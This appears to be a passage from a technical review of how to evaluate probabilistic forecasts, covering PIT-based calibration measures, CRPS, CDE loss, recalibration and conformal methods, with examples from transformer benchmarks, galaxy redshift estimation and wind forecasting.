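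Coverage and W1 sometimes agree. Yadav and colleagues tried to fix SWAG's calibration by raising its variance setting in six steps from 1 to 64. W1 fell at each step, from 0.215 to 0.116 overall, while coverage of the 95% interval rose from 9% to 60%. When forecasts are far too narrow, almost any widening improves both measures. The reversals in the weather and transformer results appeared after scaling had removed this large, shared error.

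### Why the CRPS preferred a different setting

Before scaling, the CRPS gives yet another ranking. The table shows the score and the two distances that make it up:

| Method | Distance to the outcome | Half the distance between samples | CRPS | W1 before scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual Dropout | 201.4 | 61.4 | 139.9 | 0.115 |
| Stochastic attention | 256.7 | 103.1 | 153.6 | 0.047 |
| MultiSWAG | 171.9 | 5.8 | 166.1 | 0.224 |
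| SWAG | 172.2 | 5.4 | 166.8 | 0.225 |
| IVON | 257.1 | 15.7 | 241.4 | 0.238 |
| HSA | 427.2 | 49.8 | 377.3 | 0.186 |

SWAG's samples are so similar that its CRPS nearly equals the absolute error of a point forecast. Its CRPS is still close to that of stochastic attention because its forecasts are more accurate. HSA has the third-lowest W1 in this table but by far the worst CRPS.

Stochastic attention averages ν random draws each time it calculates an attention output, so the spread of that output is proportional to 1/√ν. Raising ν from 9 to 25 cuts the spread to 60% of its value at ν = 9. This change also lowered the CRPS but raised W1 from 0.040 to 0.093. The PIT histogram at ν = 25 was clearly U-shaped, with more than twice the share of outcomes expected under uniformity in one end bar and four times in the other.

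The CRPS is a proper score, so it would favour the right spread if ν changed only the spread around a fixed, correct centre. But the randomness also makes the centre worse. The average of the 19 samples has a root mean square error of 323 at ν = 9 and 268 at ν = 100. Independent noise in the samples would mostly average out and would explain less than a tenth of the increase in squared error. The rest is probably a shift in the network's average output, because random changes in one layer pass through later nonlinear layers. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that the average of the random forecasts isn't exactly the original forecast.

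Someone who needs intervals with accurate coverage would choose ν = 9, and someone who wants the smallest average CRPS would choose ν = 25. Yadav and colleagues prefer ν = 9 because a proper score can improve for several reasons and doesn't show which one applies. One could also set ν to 25, which gives a better centre, and then use temperature scaling to restore the spread. This might improve both coverage and CRPS, but Yadav and colleagues did not try it.

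### Where narrow intervals were a fault

The third benchmark applies the methods to eight small regression datasets, with MC Dropout, a simpler form of dropout, in place of Contextual Dropout. Stochastic attention had the lowest W1 on six datasets and, compared with the scaled competing methods, the narrowest intervals on seven. The narrow intervals are less impressive because they often covered too few outcomes. On the five datasets where the underlying model was least accurate, stochastic attention's 90% intervals covered 36% to 79% of outcomes, while those of the scaled competing methods covered 89% to 93%.

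The method did worst on a dataset on wine quality. The fitted ν was 1, its lowest possible value, in all 20 train-test splits, so the method couldn't widen its forecasts further. Its intervals covered 36% of outcomes, and its W1 was 0.183. They were less than half as wide as those of any rival, but that isn't a merit at this level of coverage, because Gneiting and colleagues' rule compares sharpness only among calibrated forecasters.

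For a 90% interval, the interval score is the width plus 20 times the distance by which the outcome falls outside the interval, so lower is better. Like the CRPS, it is proper. Yadav and colleagues use it to compare stochastic attention with conformal prediction. On the wine data, stochastic attention scored 5.64, with 0.83 from width and the rest from the penalty for misses. The conformal intervals were 2.5 times as wide and scored 2.78. Over all eight datasets, conformal prediction covered between 88% and 91% of outcomes. It had the better interval score on five datasets, and stochastic attention did better on the three where the underlying model was most accurate. However, conformal prediction gives only one interval at a chosen level, so PIT values and W1 can't be computed for it.

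Yadav and colleagues also tested the methods on cases unlike the training data by holding out the rows with the highest values of one input at a time. After scaling, the competing methods averaged a W1 of 0.155 to 0.172 and coverage of 69% to 81%, while unscaled stochastic attention averaged a W1 of 0.224 and coverage of 49%. But on a dataset about the energy use of buildings, coverage after scaling still ranged from 12% to 62%.

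### A control that ignores the data

A benchmark can also include a forecaster that is useless by design. *Evaluation of probabilistic photometric redshift estimation approaches* (Schmidt, Malz and colleagues, 2021) included one in a comparison of methods for galaxies. The expansion of the universe stretches the light of distant galaxies, and astronomers use the amount of stretching, called redshift, to work out distances. Measuring redshift precisely requires a spectrum, which takes too long for the billions of galaxies that the Rubin Observatory will photograph, so astronomers estimate it from a galaxy's brightness in six colour filters. Two galaxies at very different distances can have the same colours, so a useful estimate is a distribution, sometimes with several peaks.

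Schmidt and colleagues compared eleven codes for estimating galaxy redshifts on a simulated catalogue. Each code used either 44,404 training galaxies with known redshifts or a matching library of galaxy spectra to produce predictive distributions for 399,356 other galaxies. The training galaxies were a random sample of the same population, which made the test as easy as possible. The catalogue contained each galaxy's true redshift but not the true distribution of redshift for galaxies with its colours, so the evaluation had the same limits as one on real data.

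The twelfth entry, trainZ, does not use the galaxies' colours. It gives every galaxy the overall distribution of redshifts in the training set, just as a climatological forecaster would. Schmidt and colleagues measured how far the PIT values were from uniform with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the Cramér–von Mises distance and a version that gives more weight to the tails. The trainZ entry beat every real code on all three, a result they call "alarming".

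They did not calculate W1, but it can't exceed the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, so it must also be small. trainZ's PIT values depart from uniformity only because the training and test samples differ by chance, which gives an average W1 of about 0.0016 at these sample sizes. A user who ranked the codes by W1, or by how close their intervals come to nominal coverage, would have good reason to choose trainZ, even though it learned nothing about individual galaxies.

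The check for marginal calibration doesn't reveal the problem either, since trainZ beat all but one of the real codes on it.

### The loss that exposed trainZ

The measure that ranked trainZ last was the conditional density estimation (CDE) loss. For a galaxy with colours x, let f(z|x) be the true density of its redshift z and f̂(z|x) the forecast density. The loss is the squared difference between the two, added up over z and averaged over galaxies. Although f is unknown, an analyst can still rank the codes by this loss:

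1. Expanding the square gives three terms, ∫ f̂² dz − 2 ∫ f̂ f dz + ∫ f² dz.
2. The middle integral is the average of f̂ at redshifts drawn from f. A galaxy's true redshift is such a draw, so the analyst can use the forecast density at the true redshift.
3. The last term doesn't depend on the forecast. It is the same for every code, so the analyst can leave it out.

The estimated loss is therefore the average of ∫ f̂(z|x)² dz − 2 f̂(z_true|x) over the test galaxies. Lower values are better, and they are usually negative. The true density minimises the expected loss, so this is a proper score, like the CRPS.

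Schmidt and colleagues also reported how often the PIT value was below 0.0001 or above 0.9999, which should happen for 0.02% of galaxies.

| Code | CDE loss | Extreme PIT values |
|---|---|---|
| FlexZBoost | −10.60 | 2.02% |
| CMNN | −10.43 | 0.34% |
| GPz | −9.93 | 0.58% |
| TPZ | −9.55 | 1.30% |
| Delight | −8.33 | 0.06% |
| SkyNet | −7.89 | 0.01% |
| BPZ | −7.82 | 1.92% |
| EAZY | −7.07 | 1.54% |
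| ANNz2 | −6.88 | 2.65% |
| METAPhoR | −6.28 | 2.29% |
| LePhare | −1.66 | 4.86% |
| trainZ | −0.83 | 0.02% |

trainZ is the only code with exactly the right share of extreme PIT values, and it has the worst loss. FlexZBoost has the best loss, partly because its developers tuned it for that measure, but its share of extreme values is 100 times too high.

If every forecast were a normal distribution with the same spread, and all were right, a loss of −10.60 would correspond to a standard deviation of 0.027 in redshift. A loss of −0.83 would correspond to 0.34, more than ten times as much.

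The real codes also ranked differently on the PIT distances and the loss. ANNz2 and FlexZBoost were the best of them on the PIT distances, but ANNz2 was ninth on the loss. CMNN, which bases each forecast on training galaxies with similar colours, had the second-best loss, although its PIT histogram had a hump and a slope. Its distributions were somewhat too wide and biased towards low redshifts, but they contained a lot of information about each galaxy.

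### Benchmarks without a control

The measures can also agree. Merz, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *DeepDISC-photoz*, compared their own image-based method, DeepDISC, with FlexZBoost and BPZ on 1,254,379 simulated galaxies. The CDE loss and all three PIT distances put the codes in the same order:

| Code | CDE loss | Largest gap between the PIT curve and the diagonal |
|---|---|---|
| DeepDISC | −4.25 | 0.012 |
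| FlexZBoost | −3.58 | 0.043 |
| BPZ | 0.60 | 0.146 |

This benchmark did not include trainZ. If the training and test galaxies came from the same population, trainZ's largest gap would have been about 0.002, smaller than that of any of the three codes. Including trainZ would also have shown that BPZ did worse than a forecast that ignores the images. A forecast equal to the overall distribution of redshifts always has a negative expected loss, because the formula reduces to minus the integral of that distribution squared, and BPZ's loss was positive. Merz and colleagues explain that BPZ's library of galaxy spectra did not match the simulated dust at high redshifts and that its distributions were too narrow.

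Researchers in this field still rely heavily on flat PIT histograms. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Photometric Redshift Estimation for LSST with a Hybrid LSTM-Mixture Density Network*, write that a uniform PIT distribution "confirms" that their outputs are well calibrated. Their training and test galaxies come from a single catalogue, so trainZ would probably have a flat histogram there too. They also report the CRPS, which would distinguish their model from trainZ.

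### When the training data are unrepresentative

trainZ's success depended on the perfect match between training and test galaxies. In practice, astronomers obtain spectra mainly for bright, nearby galaxies. Crafford, Malz and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Effects of Spectroscopic Training Set Imperfection on Photometric Redshift Performance*, repeated the test of trainZ and four real codes with training sets that lacked some kinds of galaxies. In one series, they removed an increasing share of galaxies above a chosen redshift. In another, they imitated the selection rules of six existing surveys, which left between 195 and 80,845 training galaxies.

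trainZ lost its advantage on the PIT check. Its PIT values shifted towards 1, because many test galaxies had higher redshifts than the training set would suggest. The effect can be large. Suppose that the training set lacks the most distant 20% of galaxies and is otherwise representative. A fifth of the PIT values are then 1 and the rest are spread evenly, so W1 rises from almost 0 to 0.10 and the 90% interval, with equal probability left out on each side, covers 72% of outcomes. For a forecaster like trainZ, W1 measures only how well the training population matches the test population.

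However, W1 is not a reliable sign of poor training data. For FlexZBoost and PZFlow, a code that models redshift and brightness jointly, the PIT histograms hardly changed when distant galaxies were missing from the training set. The CDE loss was also limited, because it often varied more between codes than between training sets, but it ranked trainZ far behind the real codes at every level of missing distant galaxies.

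Missing forecasts can also distort a benchmark, because a score that leaves them out favors a code that returns none for the hard cases. When Crafford and colleagues trained PZFlow on data that imitated one survey, the code returned no forecast for 82% of the test galaxies, and its CDE loss on the rest was surprisingly good.

### Comparing forecasts with a known truth

These benchmarks use working methods, so they reveal faults that a designer of simulations might not think of, such as the accuracy HSA lost in retraining. But they can't show how good a forecast could have been. Nobody knows how wide an ideal forecaster's intervals would be for the weather three days ahead, so we can't tell how much of HSA's extra width comes from avoidable ignorance.

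Crafford and colleagues trained a statistical model on a million simulated galaxies to learn the joint distribution of redshift and brightness, then drew their training and test galaxies from this model. Because the model can also calculate the true distribution of redshift for any given set of brightnesses, they could compare each forecast with the true distribution for that galaxy.

Even then, the result depended on the choice of distance. When distant galaxies were missing from the training set, trainZ did slightly better than the real codes on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between forecast and truth. A narrow forecast that is slightly misplaced barely overlaps a narrow true distribution, so the largest gap between their cumulative distributions is close to the maximum of 1. trainZ's broad distribution overlaps every true one, which keeps the gap smaller. trainZ did worse than the real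 codes on the Wasserstein distance between forecast and truth, as one would hope. Crafford and colleagues measure this distance in units of redshift rather than on the PIT scale.

The truth is known because a model generated the galaxies, but that model is the same kind as PZFlow, one of the competitors. This may give PZFlow an advantage that it wouldn't have with real galaxies.

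## What happens when a calibration summary is optimised

In Yadav and colleagues' benchmark, temperature scaling improved the rival models' coverage by fitting one number to held-out data, but it did not change the centres of their forecasts. Other researchers have optimised calibration scores in more elaborate ways, either by adjusting finished forecasts or by adding a calibration penalty to the training loss. Their experiments show what else changes when coverage or W1 improves.

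### Quantile recalibration

Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon proposed quantile recalibration in 2018. It uses a forecaster's past PIT values to correct new forecasts:

1. Set aside some calibration cases that play no part in training the model.
2. Calculate the PIT value of each calibration case.
3. Let G(u) be the share of these values that are at most u.
4. For a new case, replace the forecast F(y) with F′(y) = G(F(y)).

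Suppose the ten PIT values from the worked example come from the calibration cases, and tomorrow's forecast is normal with a mean of 20 °C and a standard deviation of 3 °C. The forecast gives a 90% chance that the temperature will be at most 23.8 °C. Eight of the ten PIT values are at most 0.90, so recalibration lowers this chance to 80%.

If G is the exact distribution of the PIT values, and is continuous and strictly increasing, the new PIT values are uniform by construction. Let Z = F(Y) be the old PIT value and p any probability:

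1. The new PIT value is G(Z).
2. G(Z) ≤ p exactly when Z ≤ G⁻¹(p).
3. The probability of this is G(G⁻¹(p)) = p.

The proof holds regardless of how good the forecasts are. In the best case, recalibration corrects them completely. For example, the town's overconfident forecaster issues a standard deviation of 1 °C when the true value is 3 °C, so G(u) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(u)/3). Applying G to the forecast CDF Φ(y − m) gives the true distribution, Φ((y − m)/3), and the average CRPS falls from 1.96 °C to 1.69 °C.

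In practice, the analyst has to estimate G from N calibration cases. If n new cases then serve as a test, the random errors in the two samples are independent and their variances add, so the average W1 after recalibration is about

0.313 √(1/n + 1/N).

After recalibration on 150 cases, the expected W1 on 100 test cases is 0.040, compared with 0.031 for a perfect forecaster. Testing on the N calibration cases themselves would be meaningless, because their new PIT values are 1/N, 2/N and so on up to 1, so W1 is 1/(2N) however bad the original forecasts were.

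### Split conformal prediction

The average coverage that conformal prediction guarantees follows from a ranking argument. In the split version, the analyst again sets aside N calibration cases, then builds a prediction set with target coverage b:

1. Choose a score that measures how badly an outcome fits its forecast, such as the absolute error.
2. Calculate the score for each calibration case and sort the results.
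3. Let k be (N + 1)b, rounded up, and take the k-th smallest score as the cutoff.
4. For a new case, include every value whose score would be at most the cutoff.

If the old and new cases are exchangeable and there are no ties, the new score is equally likely to take any of the N + 1 positions in the sorted list. The set contains the outcome when its score is among the k lowest, so the probability of coverage is exactly k/(N + 1). This is at least b and less than b + 1/(N + 1). *Calibrated Predictive Distributions from Sample-Based Generators* (Wang, Tzeng and colleagues, 2026) proves both bounds for intervals built from PIT values. With eight calibration cases and a target of 90%, k is 9 but there are only eight calibration scores, so the set has to include every number.

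Dheur and Ben Taieb prove that quantile recalibration is a case of this procedure. Use the PIT value as the score and look for an upper limit only, so that the prediction set runs from minus infinity to some temperature. The cutoff is the k-th smallest calibration PIT value, and the upper limit is the forecast's quantile at that value. Quantile recalibration gives the same limit, provided that G divides the count of PIT values by N + 1 instead of N. The ten PIT values and the forecast for tomorrow then give these results:

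| Target level | k | k-th smallest PIT value | Original quantile | New quantile | Guaranteed coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 0.08 | 16.2 °C | 15.8 °C | 18.2% |
| 50% | 6 | 0.58 | 20.0 °C | 20.6 °C | 54.5% |
| 90% | 10 | 0.99 | 23.8 °C | 27.0 °C | 90.9% |
| 95% | 11 | none | 24.9 °C | no limit | 100% |

The usual version, which divides by N, lacks the exact guarantee but differs little when N is large. Dheur and Ben Taieb see the equivalence as a likely reason both methods calibrate well on new data.

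### Why neither step adds information

The climatological forecaster already has uniform PIT values, so G(u) = u and recalibration changes nothing. In fact, recalibration turns every constant forecast into the climatological one. Suppose that a forecaster issues a normal distribution with a mean of 0 °C and a standard deviation of 1 °C for the town every day, and let H be the distribution of the town's temperatures. The PIT value F(Y) is at most u when Y is at most F⁻¹(u), so G(u) = H(F⁻¹(u)). The recalibrated forecast is therefore

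G(F(y)) = H(F⁻¹(F(y))) = H(y).

This forecaster's W1 has fallen from almost 0.5 to 0, and its coverage is now perfect at every level, although it has used no information about the day's weather. Its CRPS is 2.82 °C, the same as the climatological forecaster's, while the informed forecaster's is still 1.69 °C.

Conformal prediction also reaches its target coverage regardless of the quality of the forecast. If the point forecast is 20 °C every day and the score is the absolute error, the 90% interval runs from 11.8 °C to 28.2 °C, like the climatological interval. With a point forecast of 0 °C every day, the interval runs from −26.4 °C to 26.4 °C. This interval also covers 90% of outcomes, but all the outcomes it misses are above it.

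G also can't correct errors that differ between cases, because it is the same for every case. Recalibration would change nothing at the coastal and valley stations, where the pooled PIT values were already uniform.

### Fifty-seven datasets in 2023

Dheur and Ben Taieb tested how well small neural networks were calibrated on 57 tabular datasets of 135 to 50,000 rows. They randomly split each dataset into 65% for training, 10% for validation, 15% for calibration and 10% for testing, and averaged the results over five such splits. One network predicted a mixture of three normal distributions and was trained to minimise the log score. A second differed only in minimising the CRPS, and a third predicted 64 quantiles.

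They measured calibration with their probabilistic calibration error (PCE), the version of W1 that averages over a grid. To find how large the average PCE would be by chance, they simulated it 10,000 times for a perfectly calibrated model on each dataset. They required significance at the 1% level after a Holm correction, which makes the threshold stricter to account for the 57 tests. Calibration failed on 11 datasets.

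The count of 11 failures is uncertain because the paper also reports p-values of zero for most of the 57 datasets, and these would fall below any Holm threshold. Even if the count is right, it doesn't show that the models were calibrated on the other 46 datasets. The smallest dataset has only about 13 test rows per split, and with so few rows a perfect forecaster would have an average W1 of about 0.09.

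Dheur and Ben Taieb then compared post-hoc methods, which correct a finished model, with penalties applied during training. The post-hoc methods were three versions of quantile recalibration for the mixture models and a conformal method for the quantile model. The penalties included a version of the PCE smooth enough for training and a measure of how far the entropy of the PIT values falls below that of a uniform distribution. For each dataset, they chose the penalty weight with the lowest PCE on the validation data among those that raised the CRPS by no more than 10%.

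- **Calibration.** Post-hoc methods had a significantly lower PCE than the penalties, whichever model they started from.
- **CRPS.** Post-hoc methods had a worse CRPS than the penalties for both mixture models. Part of the reason is the 10% limit, which protected the CRPS of the penalised models. For the quantile model, the conformal method was better on both measures.
- **Log score.** Recalibration with straight lines between the calibration PIT values made the log score significantly worse. A smooth curve largely avoided this.
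- **Sharpness.** Larger penalty weights improved calibration but made the distributions wider and both scores worse. With the chosen weights, however, penalties improved the calibration of the log-score model without harming its scores or sharpness.

Using both approaches together did not significantly improve calibration, and it raised the CRPS and the log score.

Training-time penalties are computed on data that the network can memorise, so PIT values can look uniform in training but not afterwards. Post-hoc methods measure the errors on new cases. The comparison is uneven, though, because the post-hoc methods had an extra 15% of the data.

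### Recalibration as part of training

Dheur and Ben Taieb (2024), in *Probabilistic Calibration by Design for Neural Network Regression*, removed this advantage by giving the uncorrected model the calibration data as extra training data. They also moved recalibration inside the training loop. At each step, the method estimates a smooth G from the current batch, and the network minimises the log score of the recalibrated forecast. If f is the density of the original forecast and g is the derivative of G, the loss for one case is

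−log f(y) − log g(F(y)).

Averaged over cases, the second term is the entropy of the PIT values, which is highest when they are uniform. Minimising the loss therefore pushes the original model's PIT values away from uniformity, whereas a calibration penalty would push them towards it. This is harmless because G corrects the PIT values and the log score applies to the corrected forecast. After training, a final recalibration on held-out cases provides the approximate guarantee.

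On most datasets, this method had a better log score than either the uncorrected model or ordinary recalibration. Its PCE was similar to that of ordinary recalibration, and both were better than the uncorrected model's. The CRPS did not differ significantly between methods. Recalibration also made all the forecasts sharper, which suggests that the original models were underconfident.

The gain depended on how badly the model fitted. It was largest when the network could predict only a single normal distribution, and with a mixture of ten normals the improvement over the uncorrected model was no longer significant. Each training step took nearly twice as long.

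### A W1 penalty in the training loss

*Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* adds W1 directly to the loss:

average CRPS + γ · W1,

where γ sets the weight of the penalty. If the model is flexible enough to produce the true distribution, the penalty doesn't change the answer, because the true distribution minimises both terms. The trade-off appears when the model can't be exactly right.

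A simulation in the study shows the trade-off with a model that can only mix two imperfect forecasts. One is a version of the unfocused forecaster, with uniform PIT values but an error in every forecast. The other matches the true distribution above its centre and is too wide below it. Minimising the log score alone gives the unfocused forecaster a weight of 0.72. As the W1 penalty grows, this weight rises to 1 and the log score worsens from 1.52 to 1.53. A penalty on tail miscalibration instead moves the weight to 0, and the log score worsens to 1.58.

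The main experiment predicts wind speed three days ahead at 124 UK weather stations. Three kinds of model correct the Met Office's ensemble forecasts: a linear model, a neural network that outputs a truncated normal distribution, and a generative network that outputs 250 samples. They were trained on 21 months of data and tested on the following 15 months. The threshold for tail calibration is 12.5 m/s, which about 2.5% of the training observations exceed. The tail penalty resembles W1 but applies to the excess PIT values, multiplied by the ratio of actual to predicted exceedances.

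A third addition is the threshold-weighted CRPS, which counts only the part of the CRPS integral above 12.5 m/s. The table gives the change in each test error with γ = 5, relative to the same model trained on the CRPS alone. Negative changes are improvements.

| Model | Added to the loss | CRPS | W1 | Tail miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | W1 | +0.28% | −17% | +10% |
| Linear | Tail penalty | +4.77% | +187% | −65% |
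| Linear | Weighted CRPS | +0.09% | +14% | −45% |
| Neural network | W1 | +0.12% | −41% | +59% |
| Neural network | Tail penalty | +0.12% | +16% | −2% |
| Neural network | Weighted CRPS | +0.11% | −10% | −49% |
| Generative network | W1 | +0.02% | −15% | −33% |
| Generative network | Tail penalty | +0.98% | +42% | −57% |
| Generative network | Weighted CRPS | +0.15% | −1% | −49% |

The W1 penalty reduced W1 in all three models while barely worsening the CRPS, but tail calibration got worse in two of them. The neural network's tail error rose by 59% while the CRPS changed by about a tenth of a percent, so monitoring the CRPS would have done little to reveal the problem. The 187% increase for the linear model was relative to a small initial W1, and was smaller in absolute terms than the improvement in the tail.

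Optimising W1 could also lead to overfitting. With larger values of γ, the linear model's W1 kept improving on the training data but stopped improving on the test data.

The study trained each network 100 times with different random starting values. The 100 versions of each had nearly the same CRPS and PIT distribution, but their tail calibration varied widely. Some versions of the truncated normal network were reasonably calibrated in the tail and others were far off, while all 100 versions of the generative network were miscalibrated there. Both the tail penalty and the weighted CRPS greatly reduced this variation. The weighted CRPS looks like the safer choice for the networks, because it roughly halved the average tail error without making W1 worse.

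The more powerful test that Wilks found in 2018 uses the Cramér distance, which squares the gaps between the PIT curve and the diagonal and is different from Wasserstein-2. The study kept W1 for speed and because the gradients of W1 and the Cramér distance point the same way, so training should give similar results. This is a conjecture, as the study reports no results for the Cramér distance. It is plausible because both distances push each PIT value towards its place in an even spread, although the Cramér distance pushes distant values harder and W1 pushes all of them equally.

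### Recalibrating one range of outcomes at a time

An analyst can recalibrate the tail separately instead of penalising errors in it. Wessel and Allen (2026), in *Towards Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Events of Interest via Outcome-Conditional Recalibration*, divide the possible outcomes into ranges, such as negative and positive prices. They apply quantile recalibration to the forecast conditional on the outcome falling in each range. They then rescale the probability of each range so that its average matches how often outcomes fall there, and join the pieces into one distribution.

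They compared recalibration by range with ordinary recalibration on ten benchmark datasets, using five ranges with equal numbers of outcomes. The calibration error was the sum of squared gaps between the PIT curve and the diagonal at ten levels. For a linear model of the temperatures at which materials become superconducting, ordinary recalibration cut the overall error from 0.0056 to 0.0004, but the average error within the five ranges barely changed, from 0.497 to 0.502. Recalibration by range cut the average error within the ranges to 0.001 but left the overall error at 0.0047, almost as high as at the start. Adding ordinary recalibration as a second step cut the overall error to 0.0003, with an average error of 0.0035 within the ranges.

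Their second test uses German day-ahead electricity prices, which were negative in 1.9% of hours between 2015 and 2020. A neural network forecast the prices for 2019 and 2020, and each week they refitted the recalibration on the previous 182 days.

| Forecast | CRPS (euros per MWh) | Overall error | Error among negative prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.65 | 0.0009 | 0.0611 |
| Ordinary recalibration | 2.67 | 0.0008 | 0.0636 |
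| Recalibration by range | 2.70 | 0.0004 | 0.0051 |

The original forecasts looked excellent overall, and ordinary recalibration had almost nothing to correct. But the forecasts overstated how far below zero prices would fall. Recalibration by range removed most of this error and raised the CRPS by about 2%, which Wessel and Allen consider negligible. At the average rate, 182 days contain only about 80 negative prices, often in consecutive hours, so the correction is based on few independent events.

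This method doesn't add information either. Within each range, it turns a constant forecast into the distribution of past outcomes in that range. Joining the pieces again gives the climatological forecast, which passes every check by range.

### Recalibrating forecasts made of samples

Wang and colleagues recalibrate forecasts that come only as samples, such as those from a diffusion model or a weather ensemble. They first use one part of the data to correct the centre and spread of the samples. They then use another part to calculate a randomised PIT value from each outcome's rank among its samples and build a conformal version of G. The final forecast keeps the corrected samples but weights them unequally. For instance, if past outcomes often fell between the lowest samples, those samples get more weight.

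Wang and colleagues used 1,000 simulated cases for each of these two steps and 5,000 for testing. In one simulation, the generator's errors in centre and spread depended on an input. They compared a correction that was the same everywhere with one that varied with the input, then recalibrated both.

| Correction before recalibration | Coverage of the 90% interval | Average error in quantile coverage | Interval width | CRPS |
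|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same everywhere | 88.7% | 1.1 points | 0.77 | 0.114 |
| Varies with the input | 89.1% | 1.1 points | 0.58 | 0.100 |

Coverage doesn't distinguish the two forecasts, but the first has intervals that are a third wider, and its coverage was uneven when the analysts split the cases by the input.

The remaining miscalibration was about what chance would produce. The Cramér–von Mises statistic, which is the squared distance multiplied by the number of test cases n, averages 1/6 for a perfect forecaster. After recalibration on N cases, it should average (1 + n/N)/6, which is 1.0 here. Wang and colleagues found averages between 0.88 and 1.03 across the simulations.

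Recalibration can improve the CRPS when the shape of the forecast is wrong in the same way for every input. In another simulation, the outcomes were skewed and the forecasts were normal with the right mean and variance. Applying the same correction to every input lowered the CRPS from 0.107 to 0.102.

Wang and colleagues then applied the method to daily precipitation forecasts from a 50-member ensemble for four grid cells covering Taiwan. They tried recalibration alone and after a correction based on season, wind and moisture in the air.

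| Grid cell | Coverage: original | Recalibrated | Corrected and recalibrated | CRPS (mm): original | Recalibrated | Corrected and recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southwest | 76.3% | 86.2% | 87.0% | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Northwest | 73.7% | 87.7% | 89.0% | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Southeast | 82.0% | 87.3% | 88.9% | 1.14 | 1.13 | 1.10 |
| Northeast | 73.4% | 82.7% | 89.5% | 1.75 | 1.75 | 1.66 |

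Recalibration alone raised the coverage of the 90% intervals by 5 to 14 points and hardly changed the CRPS. Most of the improvement in CRPS came with the correction, which added new information about the weather.

Wang and colleagues randomly assigned days from 2018 to 2022 to the calibration and test sets, which makes the two sets alike. In this respect the test was easier than real forecasting, where a weather service has to calibrate on past seasons and forecast the next one.

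### Random forecasts that are calibrated for every case

Zhao and colleagues tried to calibrate forecasts for each individual input. Finite data cannot confirm this property for a deterministic forecaster, so they made the forecasts random. For each case, the method draws a number r uniformly between 0 and 1, and a network turns the input and r into a normal distribution. Training penalises |F(y) − r|, the absolute difference between the PIT value and r. If the two always match, the PIT value for any input is uniform because r is.

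Requiring the PIT value to be close to r makes forecasts less sharp. For a given r, this has to hold for every outcome that is likely at that input, so if outcomes vary a lot, the distribution has to be very wide. Zhao and colleagues therefore add the log score to the loss and adjust its weight relative to the calibration term. On US community crime data, more weight on calibration lowered W1 for the worst-calibrated 20% of test cases, but gave wider distributions and a worse log score. Ordinary recalibration improved W1 over all cases but did not help the worst groups.

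The method is most useful when people can exploit a forecaster's errors. Suppose that a bank predicts each customer's creditworthiness and approves a loan if it predicts at most a 25% chance that the customer's score is below its threshold. An approved customer whose score is in fact below the threshold then has a PIT value of at most 0.25. If the PIT values are uniform over all customers, at most a quarter of customers can be approved but unqualified. But this limit fails if the customers who apply are the ones the bank overrates. With individual calibration, the limit holds for any group of applicants, as long as they apply before the random draw.

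In Zhao and colleagues' simulation, the randomised forecaster earned the bank less than the ordinary one when customers applied at random, but more when customers had learned to predict whether an application would pay off.

The guarantee is weaker than it sounds for a single user, because it holds over many random draws for the same person. It no longer holds if the draws are averaged into one stable forecast.

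### Good scores from useless forecasts

Zhao and colleagues also describe a useless forecaster that passes their calibration test. In a version for the town, the forecaster draws a random number V from a standard normal distribution each day and issues a normal distribution with a mean of 20 + 100V °C and a standard deviation of 100 °C. The actual temperature varies so little compared with 100 °C that the PIT value is close to Φ(−V), which is uniformly distributed. W1 is about 0.0002 in the long run. The 90% interval covers about 90% of outcomes whatever the weather, but it is 329 °C wide. The average CRPS is 56 °C, twenty times the climatological forecaster's.

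Coverage at a single level is even easier to manipulate. Before each daily temperature forecast, a forecaster can check what share of past outcomes fell inside their 90% intervals. If the share is below 90%, they give an interval from −100 °C to 100 °C. Otherwise, they give one from 1,000 °C to 1,001 °C. After a year, their coverage is within 0.3 points of 90%, while an honest forecaster with correct intervals would typically be 1 or 2 points off.

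The same trick works for W1. The forecaster replaces the random V with values chosen in advance, so that the PIT values over 1,000 days land near 0.0005, 0.0015 and so on up to 0.9995. As the issued distributions get wider, W1 approaches 1/(4n), which is 0.00025 for n = 1,000, while a perfect forecaster averages 0.0099. A W1 far below what chance alone produces is therefore a reason to examine the forecaster's method. In both cases, the widths and the CRPS would immediately reveal the trick.

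## Records of real forecasts in energy, economics, weather and public health

Interval widths and the CRPS matter just as much for calibrated forecasts of wind speeds or inflation rates. Real records also cover both calm periods and crises, so a summary of the whole record can hide years when the forecasts failed.

### Two-hour wind forecasts at Stateline

Gneiting and colleagues tried out their rule on forecasts for the Stateline wind energy centre, on the border between Oregon and Washington. Each forecast gave a distribution for the average wind speed in one hour, two hours ahead. The record has a forecast for every hour from May to November 2003, which makes 5,136. Three methods competed:

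- Persistence takes the latest wind speed and adds each of the 19 most recent errors of that rule, which gives 19 possible values.
- The autoregressive method predicts wind speed from its daily cycle and its recent values. It issues a normal distribution and moves any probability below zero to zero.
- The regime-switching space–time method (RST) also uses readings from two weather towers nearby, and fits a separate model to each type of wind regime.

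| Method | Coverage, 50% interval | Coverage, 90% interval | Width, 50% interval (m/s) | Width, 90% interval (m/s) | CRPS (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 50.9% | 89.2% | 2.63 | 7.51 | 1.20 |
| Autoregressive | 55.6% | 90.4% | 2.74 | 6.55 | 1.12 |
| RST | 51.2% | 88.4% | 2.20 | 5.31 | 0.97 |

The autoregressive method has the best coverage of the three at the 90% level, where RST has the worst, but it is clearly the worst at the 50% level. Its PIT histogram had a hump, whereas the histograms of the other two methods looked flat.

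Chance can't explain the autoregressive method's excess of 5.6 points at the 50% level. If the forecasts were independent, the standard errors would be 0.7 points at the 50% level and 0.4 at the 90% level. Two-hour forecasts issued every hour overlap, so even a perfect forecaster's misses can be correlated one hour apart, but this raises the standard errors by at most a factor of √2. The excess is therefore more than five standard errors. RST's shortfall of 1.6 points at the 90% level is at least 2.7 standard errors, so its intervals were probably a little too narrow.

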